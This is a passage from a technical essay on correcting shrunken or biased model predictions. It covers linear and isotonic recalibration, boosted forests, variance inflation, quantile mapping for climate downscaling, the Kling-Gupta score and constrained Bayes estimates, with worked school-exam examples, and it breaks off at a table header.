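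A linear correction has only two numbers to estimate, so it soon stops improving with more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares corrections for a language model that grades texts. A linear correction halved the average absolute error, to 0.356 with 100 reference grades and 0.359 with 1,500, and the correlation with the reference grades stayed at 0.896. A neural network that learned a curved correction reduced the error to 0.340 with 100 grades and 0.320 with 1,500. It also raised the correlation to 0.922. However, the researchers had built a curve into the grading errors, which favoured the neural network.

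### How much data a line needs

Estimating the line's slope and intercept from n calibration cases adds about 2 × 64/n to the MSE in the school example, and somewhat more when n is small. With 100 pupils, the correction removes 9 from the cautious forecaster's MSE and adds 1.3. With 20 pupils, it removes 9 and adds about 7, so it hardly helps. Applying it to the calibrated forecaster with 20 pupils would raise the MSE from 64 to about 71. Recalibration is therefore worthwhile only if the slope component of the MSE, plus any squared mean error, is clearly larger than twice the residual component divided by n.

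The correction also changes the errors, so the school should re-estimate the spread of any forecast distribution. The cautious forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 8.5 before the correction and 8 after it. *Anchor-MoE* (2025), which describes a neural network that predicts distributions, fits such a line on a small separate set of cases but leaves the predicted variance unchanged.

### Which cases to fit the correction on

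A line fitted to the training cases can correct too little or too much, because a model's training predictions may make its shrinkage look smaller than it is, as with a random forest, or larger, as with ridge regression.

Setting some cases aside solves the problem but leaves fewer for training. Cross-fitting avoids this loss. The school splits its records into five parts, trains the model on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every pupil has a prediction from a model trained without that pupil's mark. It then fits the line to all these predictions and trains the final model on all the records. The slope may be slightly too high, because models trained on 80 percent of the records tend to shrink predictions a little more than the final model does.

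A random forest's out-of-bag predictions serve the same purpose without extra training, and the standard R program for random forests can fit a correction line to them. Malhotra and Karanicolas fitted their corrections to ordinary training predictions and still reduced the error on several datasets. On artificial data, a separate validation set gave a slightly better correction, but they thought the improvement too small to justify a smaller training set, so they used the training data for real problems. Fitting to training predictions would have failed with fully grown trees, whose training predictions don't show the bias.

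### Curves and steps

Shrinkage often varies across the range of predictions, and a straight line can't capture that. Random forests shrink most near the ends of the range, so Malhotra and Karanicolas also fitted an S-shaped curve with four parameters. Most of the gain still came from the line. For concrete strength, the MSE was 11.2 without correction, 8.9 with the line and 8.3 with the curve, although the test set had only about 20 cases. For aircraft wing noise, the MSE was 8.5 with the line and 8.4 with the curve.

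Isotonic regression, also known as monotone recalibration, assumes only that the average outcome never falls as the prediction rises. The school sorts pupils by prediction and looks for places where the marks fall. Suppose pupils with predictions of 52, 54, 56 and 58 scored 50, 61, 57 and 66. The second mark is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, 59. The corrected predictions are 50, 59, 59 and 66. If any marks still fell, the method would keep merging until none did.

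Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, recommend isotonic recalibration for insurance prices because it has no settings to tune and needs only a model that ranks customers correctly. They prove that the recalibrated function has fewer steps, on average, when the data are noisier. In one simulation with 100 cases, it had 46 steps when the noise had a standard deviation of 2 and 13 steps when the standard deviation was 20.

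The method is weakest at the ends of the prediction range. If the pupil with the highest prediction also has the highest mark, that one mark becomes the corrected prediction for everyone at the top. Wüthrich and Ziegel saw this when they recalibrated a neural network's predictions of 683 Swedish motorcycle insurance claims. The method produced 23 steps, and a single observation determined the highest step, so they manually merged that step with the one below.

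Each step is the average outcome of its cases, so the result is exactly calibrated on the data used to fit it. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* that exact calibration on new cases is generally unattainable, because even the overall average outcome can't be learned exactly from a finite sample. They calculate an interval around each corrected prediction that contains a calibrated prediction with a chosen probability. The interval narrows as the data grow.

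### Boosted trees and neural networks

*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) tests how well isotonic recalibration works for several kinds of models. The data describe 500,000 car insurance policies with simulated claims, so each policy's true expected number of claims is known. The study fitted two regression models, two neural networks and two boosted-tree models, and deliberately overfitted one network and one boosted model. It recalibrated each model on its own training data, simulated new claims 100 times, and counted how often a test at the 5 percent level rejected the hypothesis that the model was calibrated. The test rejected the true model 1 to 3 times in 100.

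| Rejections out of 100 | 300,000 training policies: before | After | 400,000 training policies: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 100 | 46 | 100 | 26 |
| Generalized additive model | 100 | 32 | 100 | 9 |
| Neural network | 100 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 96 | 80 | 54 |
| Overfitted neural network | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Overfitted boosted trees | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

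Recalibration improved the calibration of the regression models and the well-tuned network but did not fully correct it. The test used 50,000 to 100,000 policies, enough to detect small errors, so a model that fails it isn't necessarily bad. For the well-tuned boosted trees, recalibration helped less and was riskier with the smaller training set, where the average test statistic fell only from 6.1 to 3.6.

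Recalibration made the overfitted boosted trees worse, raising the average test statistic from 11.4 to 15.4. The overfitted model ranks its training policies partly by the claims that happened to occur, so the steps fitted to that ranking don't hold for new claims. Fitting the correction to held-out policies would avoid this problem. For models that don't overfit, reusing the training data may do little harm. Wüthrich and Ziegel mention applications of a related method in which splitting the data made no relevant difference to accuracy.

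### Fitting a second model to the errors

A boosted forest corrects a random forest's predictions with a second random forest. The forecaster calculates the error of each training case's out-of-bag prediction, trains the second forest to predict these errors from the original predictors, and adds its output to the first forest's prediction. The corrected predictions may still have predictable errors, so the forecaster can repeat the procedure.

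Ghosal and Hooker (2018), in *Boosting Random Forests to Reduce Bias*, explain why fitting a second forest to the first one's errors works. All the trees in a forest are built the same way, so they tend to pick up the same part of the pattern and miss the rest. A second forest that has only the missed part to predict can pick up some of it. Adding one such forest beat both ordinary forests and gradient boosting in all their experiments.

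Chen and colleagues compared this method with lines and curves fitted to out-of-bag predictions. They generated data from a standard test function,

f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with each predictor spread evenly between 0 and 1, and added random noise. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and measured the MSE on 2,000 new cases. The noise variance is the smallest possible MSE.

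| Noise variance | Training cases | No correction | Line | Cubic curve | Second forest | Best boosted forest | Boosted forest with most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 6.44 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 3.39 | 2.95 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 200 | 9.42 | 7.11 | 7.19 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 200 | 21.90 | 20.58 | 20.82 | 20.85 | 20.85 | 26.45 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.63 |

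With little noise, a line removed nearly half of the avoidable error, and a boosted forest removed almost two-thirds. With a noise variance of 16, the line did best, and further rounds of boosting made the forest much worse than no correction. Those rounds reduced the squared bias from 4.39 to 0.45, but the predictions' variance across training samples rose from about 1.5 to 10 because the later forests were mostly fitting noise.

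The 13 real datasets gave similar results. For the resistance of yacht hulls, the MSE fell from 12.9 to 5.8 with a line and to 1.7 with a second forest. For the age of abalone, a shellfish, predicted from weak predictors, the MSE stayed at 4.6 with a line and rose to 4.85 with a second forest. Ghosal and Hooker's claim of near-universal improvement therefore seems too strong for noisy data. Chen and colleagues suggest adding correction rounds until the average error over many random test splits starts to rise, which usually happened after about two rounds. A forecaster who does this needs other cases to estimate the final error, having already used the test cases to choose the model.

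Xu and colleagues used a second random forest to correct their map of tree heights in Gabon. The average error shrank from −5.2 to −1.7 metres for tall trees and from 4.5 to 0.7 metres for small trees. But the root mean squared error over all places rose from 4.51 to 4.58 metres. The averages for tall and small trees group errors by actual height, so they are poor evidence that the forecast improved. The correction improved every measure only with more than about 2,500 training cases.

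Adding more trees to the first forest does not reduce its bias. *Lassoed Forests* (2025) proposes giving the trees unequal weights instead. It sets the weights with a lasso regression and uses out-of-bag and cross-validated errors to determine how far the result moves from the plain average.

### The residual bootstrap and weaker penalties

The residual bootstrap estimates bias by running the method on artificial data whose true averages are known. The forecaster treats the model's predictions as the true averages, adds randomly chosen residuals to make new outcomes, and retrains the model on them. This is repeated many times. The average difference between the retrained predictions and the original ones estimates the bias, which the forecaster subtracts from the original predictions. *Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods* (2015) gives an approximation for tree ensembles that only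 doubles the computation needed for training, and reports improvements in accuracy of up to 70 percent over random forests. In Ghosal and Hooker's comparisons, their boosted forests did better than these corrected forests.

With ridge regression, fitting a second model to the errors gives the same correction as the residual bootstrap. In the school example with 20 past pupils and a penalty of 5, ridge regression multiplies every distance from 50 by 0.8 on average, so a pupil who should get 62 is predicted to get 59.6. A second ridge model fitted to the errors recovers 80 percent of the missing 2.4 marks, which raises the prediction to 61.5. For the residual bootstrap, retraining on artificial data in which such pupils average 59.6 gives a prediction of 57.7. The estimated bias is therefore −1.9, and subtracting it from 59.6 also gives 61.5.

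Both corrections amount to using a weaker penalty, here about 0.8 instead of 5. They reduce the part of the MSE that comes from uncertainty in the slope from 3.5 to 3.0. Further rounds of correction bring the model closer to ordinary least squares, and this part of the MSE rises again toward 3.2. Choosing the best penalty, 1.8, from the start would have given 2.9, so it makes sense to retune a penalised model before correcting it.

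With several predictors, a recalibration line stretches all predictions by the same factor, while a weaker penalty mostly undoes shrinkage in the directions where the predictors vary little and the estimates are least reliable. If the predictions have the right pattern but too little spread, the line is safer.

A weaker penalty doesn't undo the flattening caused by noisy predictors. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) trained linear regressions and neural networks on data with y = 2x and noise added to x. When the noise had the same standard deviation as x, the slope of the predictions against the true x was 1 instead of 2, whatever the penalty. But the flatter slope is the right one for forecasts from equally noisy data.

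### Where recalibration fails

**Few extreme cases.** The ends of a fitted curve depend on a handful of cases. In one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, on the performance of 209 computers, correcting the forest's predictions with a line lowered the MSE from 3,379 to 2,692. A cubic curve raised it to 18,735, and a spline, a chain of smoothly joined curves, raised it to 19,992. A flexible correction can therefore reduce error on average but still produce very large errors in a few cases. A line is better when extreme cases are scarce, though it too extrapolates beyond the calibration data.

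A recalibration line is right only as long as the model and the cases stay the same. If the cautious forecaster stops halving the distances but the school keeps doubling them, the recalibrated predictions have a standard deviation of 12 and an MSE of 100, the same MSE as predicting 50 for everyone. The school should refit the line whenever it changes the model, the marking or the exam, and check the slope on each new year's results.

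A recalibration line can't correct bias that varies with the predictors among cases with the same prediction. Suppose that among pupils with the same prediction, half attend evening classes and score 4 marks more than predicted, while the others score 4 marks less. If this happens at every prediction, the recalibration slope is 1 and the line changes nothing, yet these errors add 16 to the MSE. Chen and colleagues' data on the heating needs of buildings seem to show this kind of bias. A line left the MSE at 1.22, but a second forest, which uses the predictors, cut it to 0.27.

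A less drastic remedy is to recalibrate on the prediction and one important predictor together. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) did this with vehicle age. Recalibrating on the price alone lowered the deviance, an error measure for insurance data, from 36,311 to 33,883 on test data. Adding vehicle age lowered it only slightly further, to 33,780, and the prices ranked the policies by risk slightly less well than before (a Gini coefficient of 0.69 instead of 0.72). Each predictor added this way leaves fewer cases for estimating each correction.

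## Stretching predictions until their variance matches the outcomes

Recalibration stretches predictions only as far as the data justify. Variance inflation stretches them until they vary as much as the outcomes:

inflated prediction = mean + [SD(y)/SD(ŷ)] × (ŷ − mean).

For the school's calibrated forecaster, the factor is 10/6, or 1.67, so a prediction of 62 becomes 70 and one of 44 becomes 40, the same predictions the bold forecaster makes. Recalibration multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by r × SD(y)/SD(ŷ), and variance inflation uses the same factor without the r. Because inflated predictions have the same SD as the outcomes, their recalibration slope is always r.

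The meteorologists Klein, Lewis and Enger suggested the method in 1959 for forecasts of five-day average temperatures in winter. Regression forecasts reached the extremes less often than the weather did, as Maraun recounts in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"*. Klein's later equation for Indianapolis, with its factor of 1.28, works the same way. Climate scientists adopted the idea to estimate local weather from global climate models, and von Storch credits their formula to a 1990 paper by Karl and colleagues.

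### The cost in squared error

Inflation makes SD(ŷ) equal to SD(y). Substituting this into the formula for the MSE of predictions with the right mean leaves

MSE of inflated predictions = 2(1 − r) × Var(y).

The best linear forecast has an MSE of (1 − r²) × Var(y), or (1 − r)(1 + r) × Var(y). Inflation therefore multiplies this MSE by 2/(1 + r). This factor is above 1 for any imperfect forecast and approaches 2 as the correlation approaches zero. In the school example it is 1.25, so the MSE rises from 64 to 80.

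| Correlation, r | MSE of best linear forecast, share of Var(y) | MSE after inflation, share of Var(y) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 54% |

Always predicting the mean gives an MSE of Var(y), or 1.00 in the table's units. Inflated predictions do worse than that when the correlation is below 0.5. When it is 0.9 or above, inflating adds little error, which helps explain why people still use the method in fields where forecasts are good.

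Glahn and Allen had already pointed out in 1966 that inflation raises the error. Von Storch proved it again for climate research and noted that the method treats all local variation as if the predictor had caused it. In the school example, inflating the predictions means assuming that coursework fully determines the exam mark.

### Users who fear a missed extreme

A larger MSE matters only to people whose losses grow with the squared error. *Event Probabilities Associated with Regression Estimates of Predictand Values* (Robinson, 1973) argues for inflation for users with other kinds of losses. It considers a user of weather forecasts who loses an amount L if a threshold is passed, unless the user has paid C for protection beforehand. This user should pay whenever the probability of passing the threshold is greater than C/L. A large error does this user no harm if the forecast and the outcome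 fall on the same side of the threshold.

Suppose a mark below 30 is a fail, and the school can pay for tutoring to stop pupils from failing. Tutoring costs 16 percent as much as a failure, so the school should tutor every pupil whose chance of failing is above 16 percent. The errors have a standard deviation of 8, so these are the pupils with a calibrated prediction below 38. If the school tutors only pupils with a calibrated prediction below 30, it will help far too few. Inflation turns a 38 into a 30, so the school will choose the right pupils if it tutors everyone with an inflated prediction below 30.

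But the factor of 1.67 is right only for that threshold and cost. If tutoring costs 5 percent as much as a failure, the school should tutor pupils with plain predictions below about 43, and the factor would have to be 2.9. If a mark below 40 counts as a fail, the factor of 1.67 selects pupils whose chance of failing is above 31 percent. Robinson's argument supports stretching the forecasts by an amount that suits one user's costs, which is unrelated to the variance of the outcomes. Robinson noted that the right factor is below 1 when protection is expensive compared with the loss. He also suggested giving the user the probability instead, which works for any costs and any threshold.

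Robinson showed that shrinking forecasts toward the long-run average improves their score on some measures of success. One such measure counts how often a forecast is closer to the outcome than the long-run average is. The school's calibrated predictions were closer than a constant 50 for 61 percent of pupils, and the inflated ones for 54 percent. The cautious forecaster, who halved every distance from 50, was closer for 66 percent, so a forecaster can score higher on this measure by shrinking too much.

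The US National Weather Service has inflated some of its wind forecasts. McAloon, in *GFS-Based MOS Wind, Temperature, and Dewpoint Temperature Guidance for Marine Locations*, describes forecasts for about 121 buoys and coastal stations. Regression equations produce the wind speeds, and a program then inflates them. McAloon states that this produces more forecasts of strong winds and a larger mean absolute error. It also lowers the weak winds, sometimes below zero, so the program has to check for negative speeds. According to the National Weather Service's *MET MOS Inflated Wind Speed (kts)*, the purpose is to improve forecasts of higher wind speeds. That may be a fair trade for a ship's captain, since an unexpected gale is worse than a needless day in port.

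### Inflated forecasts of extremes in a simulation

Maraun tested whether inflation improves forecasts of extremes, using 100,000 simulated cases for each of three correlations. He compared three ways of forecasting whether the outcome would exceed its median or its 95th percentile. The first predicts that it will if the regression's predicted mean is above the threshold. The second applies the same rule to the inflated prediction. The third uses the whole forecast distribution to calculate the probability that the outcome exceeds the threshold.

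He scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an exceedance as 1 and anything else as 0. A yes-or-no forecast counts as a probability of 1 or 0. The table shows skill compared with always forecasting the long-run frequency, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better, and negative is worse.

| Threshold and forecast | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.9 |
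|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile, plain | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| 95th percentile, inflated | −0.61 | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| 95th percentile, probability | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Median, plain | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Median, inflated | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Median, probability | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Inflation doesn't affect forecasts of whether an outcome will exceed the median, because stretching a prediction never moves it across the median. For the 95th percentile, inflated forecasts scored worse than uninflated ones at every correlation, although Klein and colleagues had introduced inflation to forecast extremes better. The probability forecasts scored best throughout.

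Of every 1,000 outcomes, 50 exceed the 95th percentile. At a correlation of 0.7, the plain forecast predicts an exceedance about 9 times and is right about 6 times. The inflated forecast predicts one 50 times, with about 20 correct predictions and 30 false alarms. Counting both false alarms and missed exceedances, the plain forecast makes about 48 mistakes and the inflated one about 61.

Maraun calls this hedging, meaning that the forecaster exaggerates to catch more extremes. But the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and Robinson's user doesn't. Inflation catches about 14 more extremes but adds about 27 false alarms, so it helps anyone who considers a miss more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. That user would still do better with the probabilities and their own cut-off.

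### Quantile mapping and local climate

Climate scientists want the full variance for a different reason. Models of crops, ecosystems and rivers need realistic daily weather as input, but a series of conditional means has too few storms, droughts and frosts. Downscaling means deriving local weather series from coarse climate models. Bürger (1996), in *Expanded downscaling for generating local weather scenarios*, designed a regression method for ecosystem models that keeps the daily variability as far as climate change permits. Von Storch objected that this method has the same fault as inflation and recommended adding random variation instead, as weather generators do.

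The disagreement continued, and the IPCC's *Weather typing*, a section of the UN climate panel's third assessment report, lists both inflation and randomisation as ways to restore variability without choosing between them. Bürger and Chen (2005), in *Regression-based downscaling of spatial variability for hydrologic applications*, ran a river model for two German basins on weather produced by randomisation, inflation and expanded downscaling. The three methods gave similar results for several essential projections of river flow, but the overall results were mixed. The timing of the weather mattered at least as much as its spatial pattern, so getting the variance right at each place was not enough.

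#### Rain in the Harz mountains

Quantile mapping, also called distribution matching, matches the whole distribution, which variance inflation does not. It finds a prediction's percentile among the model's past predictions and replaces the prediction with the observed value at the same percentile. In the school example, a prediction of 62 is at the 97.7th percentile of the predictions, and the 97.7th percentile of the marks is 70, so 62 becomes 70. When both distributions are bell curves, quantile mapping and variance inflation give identical results. Quantile mapping can also correct skewed variables such as rainfall.

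Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, argued that quantile mapping is inflation whenever scientists use it to turn predictions for a large area into predictions for a single place. He mapped daily rainfall for 1961 to 2000 from one 25-kilometre square of a regional climate model, in Germany's eastern Harz mountains, onto the records of 20 rain gauges inside the square. At every gauge, the mapped rainfall had exactly the observed distribution.

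Together, the 20 series were badly wrong because all of them came from the same number each day. A heavy day in the model became a heavy day at every gauge, whereas real downpours often hit some gauges and miss others. The gauge at Stiege, on a hill, gets more rain on average than the one at Thale, in a valley. On some real days Thale gets more, but in the mapped series it never does. The mapped series also had too many days without rain anywhere in the square, and the extremes of the area's average rainfall were about 30 percent too high.

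Suppose each rain gauge has a standard deviation of 10 and any two gauges have a real correlation of 0.6. The average of 20 gauges then has a standard deviation of 7.9, because local differences partly cancel. If the 20 stretched predictions rise and fall exactly together, nothing cancels, and their average has a standard deviation of 10, which is 27 percent too high. An engineer who used these predictions in a flood model for a small river would greatly overestimate the risk.

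Maraun still considers quantile mapping reasonable if the observations describe areas as large as the model's grid squares, since it then corrects the model's errors instead of inventing local detail. He expects less damage for temperature, which varies more smoothly from place to place. Someone who needs only the total rain over a river's catchment can map that total directly.

#### Trends

Multiplying a series by 1.67 also multiplies its trend by 1.67. If a regression correctly predicts local warming of 0.3 degrees per decade, stretching its predictions by that factor raises the trend to 0.5 degrees per decade. The extra 0.2 degrees has no physical cause. It comes from day-to-day variation that the regression couldn't explain, so a worse predictor produces a larger false trend.

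Quantile mapping of rainfall can change trends unevenly, because it may stretch high values more than low ones. At Thale, the highest winter values occurred early in the simulated record. The mapping raised them by about 80 percent and the lower values toward the end by about 30 percent. This made the downward trend in winter maxima steeper by 0.9 millimetres per decade, or 86 percent. The mapping had little effect on trends that were weak in the model.

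Bürger defended inflation in a 2014 comment on Maraun's paper. By Maraun's account, Bürger argued that the criticism assumes local trends follow large-scale ones, when mountains and valleys can make them differ. He also said that inflation doesn't affect trends, and he criticised randomisation.

Maraun agreed that trends can differ from place to place but denied that this justifies inflation. If the large-scale weather determines the local trend, a regression fitted to each place can capture it, and inflation then makes the correct trend too large. If the local trend has causes that the large-scale predictors don't contain, the regression gets the trend wrong, and inflation multiplies the wrong trend. Maraun's argument is stronger because the inflation factor depends only on the unexplained variance and so contains no information about local trends.

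Inflation can happen to bring a trend closer to the truth when the predictor is noisy. In the earlier example of marking errors, exam marks rise by 7.5 for each unit of true attainment, but the regression slope on coursework is only 6, so the regression predicts too small an improvement when attainment really rises. Inflation raises the slope to 10, which is too large. The right correction uses an estimate of the measurement error, which in this case means multiplying the slope by 1.25.

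*Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?* (2025) tests quantile mapping under strong warming. It treats a detailed simulation of European weather as the truth, blurs it from a 0.11-degree grid to a 2-degree grid, and measures how well six methods recover the detail. Because the truth is simulated, the methods can be tested up to 2100. In the calibration period, 1981 to 2010, ordinary quantile mapping did about as well as a variant called CDF-t. For 2071 to 2100, ordinary quantile mapping failed to reproduce the simulated climate change and had larger errors in the means, standard deviations and extremes than CDF-t and its variants.

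The two methods look up future values in different distributions. Suppose a coarse model's temperatures average 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, a station's average 15 with a standard deviation of 5, and the model warms by 3 degrees. Ordinary quantile mapping looks up future days in the model's past distribution, so the mapped station warms by 5 degrees. CDF-t first estimates the station's future distribution by applying the old relation between the two distributions to the model's new one. Here that gives a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 5. CDF-t then maps the model's future days onto this distribution, so the station warms by 3 degrees and keeps its variability. Users who test only on past data can't see the difference. However, the experiment covers a single climate model, and its artificial errors come only from blurring.

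The harm also depends on how scientists use the results. Maurer and Pierce (2014), in *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes*, found that quantile mapping can change the difference in average rainfall that a model simulates between two periods, but does not adversely affect the average over many models. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that average many models, but less so for an engineer who works with one. Preserving a model's trend is desirable only if the trend is credible.

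### River models and the Kling-Gupta score

Hydrologists tune a model of river flow by adjusting its parameters, such as how fast water drains from the soil, until the simulated flow matches the measured flow. Traditionally they maximise the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 − MSE/Var(y). A score of 0 means the model is no better than always predicting the average flow.

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, worked out what this does to the spread of the simulated flows. Write α for SD(ŷ)/SD(y). If the means are equal, dividing the formula for the MSE by Var(y) gives

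Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency = 2rα − α².

As with the exam forecasters, the best ratio is α = r, and the maximum is r². Tuning a model to minimise squared error therefore favours parameters that make the simulated flow vary less than the real flow, by a factor close to the correlation. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a defect, because hydrologists also want a simulation to reproduce the range of flows, including floods and dry spells.

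They proposed a different score, now known as the Kling-Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²],

where β is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and for any given correlation the score is highest when α and β are both 1. The two scores disagree about the school's forecasters.

| | Cautious | Calibrated | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of standard deviations, α | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
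| Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Kling-Gupta efficiency | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Gupta and colleagues tuned a simple river model to each score in 49 Austrian basins, using five years of data for tuning and three for testing. When they tuned to the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, α ended up close to r and was within 10 percent of 1 in only 18 percent of the basins. When they tuned to the Kling-Gupta efficiency, α was within 10 percent of 1 in all of them. Switching to the Kling-Gupta efficiency barely changed the correlations and lowered the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency only slightly. It also brought the total volume of water within 10 percent of the observed volume in every basin, up from 84 percent of basins. That improvement comes from the score's term for the mean, not from matching the variance.

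On the Zaya River, tuning to the Kling-Gupta efficiency raised the correlation from 0.714 to 0.733, moved α from 0.871 to 1.026 and removed nearly all the error in the mean, yet the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency fell from 0.484 to 0.452. This result, which Gupta and colleagues call paradoxical, follows from the Nash-Sutcliffe formula, because α moved further from r and the extra spread lowered the efficiency more than the slightly better correlation raised it.

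They defend matching by asking whether the model can simulate a flood when one occurs. They judge this by the outcome slope, which is r² for a model tuned to squared error and r for one with matched variance. On the Pitten River, a model tuned to the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency had a recalibration slope of 0.96 and an outcome slope of 0.77, so floods looked underestimated even though the simulated flows were right on average. Grouping by outcome always has this effect. Matching the variance reduces the apparent underestimate but doesn't make the simulation a better guide to any particular flood. A hydrologist issuing warnings needs to know how much water usually follows a given simulated flow, which the recalibration slope describes.

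#### Criticism of the score

Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, objects that the Kling-Gupta efficiency is an arbitrary combination of three measures. It breaks down for variables with an average of zero, such as deviations from normal temperature, because calculating β then requires dividing by zero. It also compresses differences between models. When the predictions have the same mean and variance as the outcomes, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is 2r − 1, so a model with a correlation of 0.5 scores 0, no better than predicting the average, but its Kling-Gupta efficiency is 0.5. The school's calibrated forecaster removes 36 percent of the squared error but has a Kling-Gupta efficiency of only 0.43, so it ranks below that model.

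Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, show that the linear model with the highest Kling-Gupta efficiency is the least-squares model with all its slopes multiplied by a variance-inflation factor, which gives the predictions the same variance as the outcomes in the training data. They also prove that no model can maximise both efficiencies at once, however much data the forecaster has. Maximising the Kling-Gupta efficiency is therefore the same as variance inflation, and it raises the MSE by the same amount.

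They also point out that, unlike the MSE, this loss is not an average of separate losses for each case. Whether 70 is a good prediction for one pupil depends on the predictions for all the others, because the loss depends on how spread out the predictions are as a group. Someone who needs a realistic set of river flows might accept this, but someone who only needs the flow of one river on one day has no reason to.

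At the correlations typical of river models, whether to match the variance often matters less than you would expect from the arguments about it. With a correlation of 0.87, matching the variance gives an MSE about 7 percent above the smallest possible. The increase is larger in basins where the model is poor.

### When the whole set is the target

Sometimes the user needs only the number of extreme cases or the spread of the outcomes, not the individual predictions. If the predictions must have the same variance as the outcomes, the most accurate method is to inflate the best forecast, which is the conditional mean. With the mean and variance of the predictions fixed, the MSE depends only on their correlation with the outcomes. No function of the available information has a higher correlation with the outcome than the conditional mean, and inflation doesn't change that correlation. Inflated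 predictions therefore have a smaller MSE than random draws with the same variance.

#### Extending a river's record

Suppose a river has ten years of flow measurements and a neighbouring river has fifty. A hydrologist can use the neighbour to estimate the forty missing years, and regression would give the smallest error for each of them. But the purpose of a long record is usually to estimate how often floods and droughts occur, and the regression estimates vary too little for that. Robert Hirsch of the US Geological Survey proposed a method in 1982 called maintenance of variance extension, or MOVE. In its simplest form, for two rivers with a positive correlation, it is

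ŷ = mean(y) + [SD(y)/SD(x)] × (x − mean(x)),

where x is the neighbour's flow and the means and standard deviations come from the years in which both rivers have measurements. The regression slope is r times as steep, so MOVE is variance inflation applied to a regression on one predictor.

In the earlier flood-wall example, estimates with the full variance would give the correct height of about 73, instead of the 64 that regression gives. Adding random noise to the regression estimates would also restore the variance, but two hydrologists would then get different records from the same data.

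MOVE's formula gives it two weaknesses. It uses an estimated standard deviation, which has a standard error of about 24 percent when it comes from ten years of data, and that error affects every flood estimate made from the extended record. MOVE also has the same problem with trends. Suppose both rivers have a standard deviation of 10, their flows have a correlation of 0.6, and the neighbour's flow was 3 units lower on average in the missing years than in the shared ones. Regression estimates that the short-record river was 1.8 units lower in the missing years, while MOVE estimates 3 units. The extended record therefore has a better spread but a less accurate average.

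#### Groundwater maps

Belitz and Stackelberg compared six corrections for tree-based models in four studies of groundwater quality, two on acidity (pH) and two on the logarithm of a chemical's concentration. They measured bias and error both for individual wells and for the whole distribution of values. Distribution matching did best on these measures overall. Matching only the mean and standard deviation did almost as well when the predictions and observations had distributions of nearly the same shape, which they checked by sorting both lists and correlating them.

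Scoring the distribution favours a method designed to reproduce it, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of measures. Scoring the distribution is reasonable if a water agency wants to know what share of an aquifer exceeds a safety limit, but an agency advising the owner of one well should give more weight to the error at individual wells.

Matching can also reduce the error at individual wells when a tree model has shrunk its predictions too much. Matched predictions have an avoidable MSE of (1 − r)² × Var(y), while raw predictions have (r − α)² × Var(y), so matching helps if α is below 2r − 1. For a forest with a correlation of 0.9 and an α of 0.75, the raw MSE is 0.213 times the outcome variance. Matching lowers it to 0.200, and a recalibration line lowers it to 0.190. An evaluator who compares only the raw and matched predictions may conclude that predictions should vary as much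 as outcomes, although most of the gain came from removing excess shrinkage.

The studies of concentration had a further complication, because a model that predicts the average logarithm gives something close to the median concentration when its predictions are converted back to ordinary units, and the average concentration is higher. If the errors in natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average is about 38 percent higher than the median. Duan's smearing estimate corrects for this by averaging over the model's actual errors during the conversion. Belitz and Stackelberg found that distribution matching and a method using Duan's estimate were both effective for concentrations in ordinary units.

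#### Estimating a population of true values

Statisticians ran into the same problem when estimating many true values at once, such as the quality of each of 1,000 hospitals. Suppose the hospitals' true effects on patients average 0 and have a variance of 1, and each measurement adds random noise that also has a variance of 1. The measured results then have a variance of 2. The best estimate for a single hospital, called the Bayes estimate, is half its measured result, because half the variance is noise. These estimates have a variance of 0.5, half that of the true effects.

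So the raw measurements vary too much and the Bayes estimates too little. The statistician Thomas Louis proposed a compromise in 1984, which Malay Ghosh extended in 1992 to a wider range of distributions. Their constrained Bayes estimates stretch the Bayes estimates until their variance matches what the data imply about the true effects. Leaving aside a small adjustment for the number of hospitals, the factor is

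√(1 + average remaining uncertainty / variance of the Bayes estimates),

where the remaining uncertainty is the variance of a hospital's true effect around its Bayes estimate. In this case both quantities are 0.5, so the factor is √2. The formula follows from the law of total variance.

| | Multiple of measured result | Variance | MSE | Share above 1.5 |
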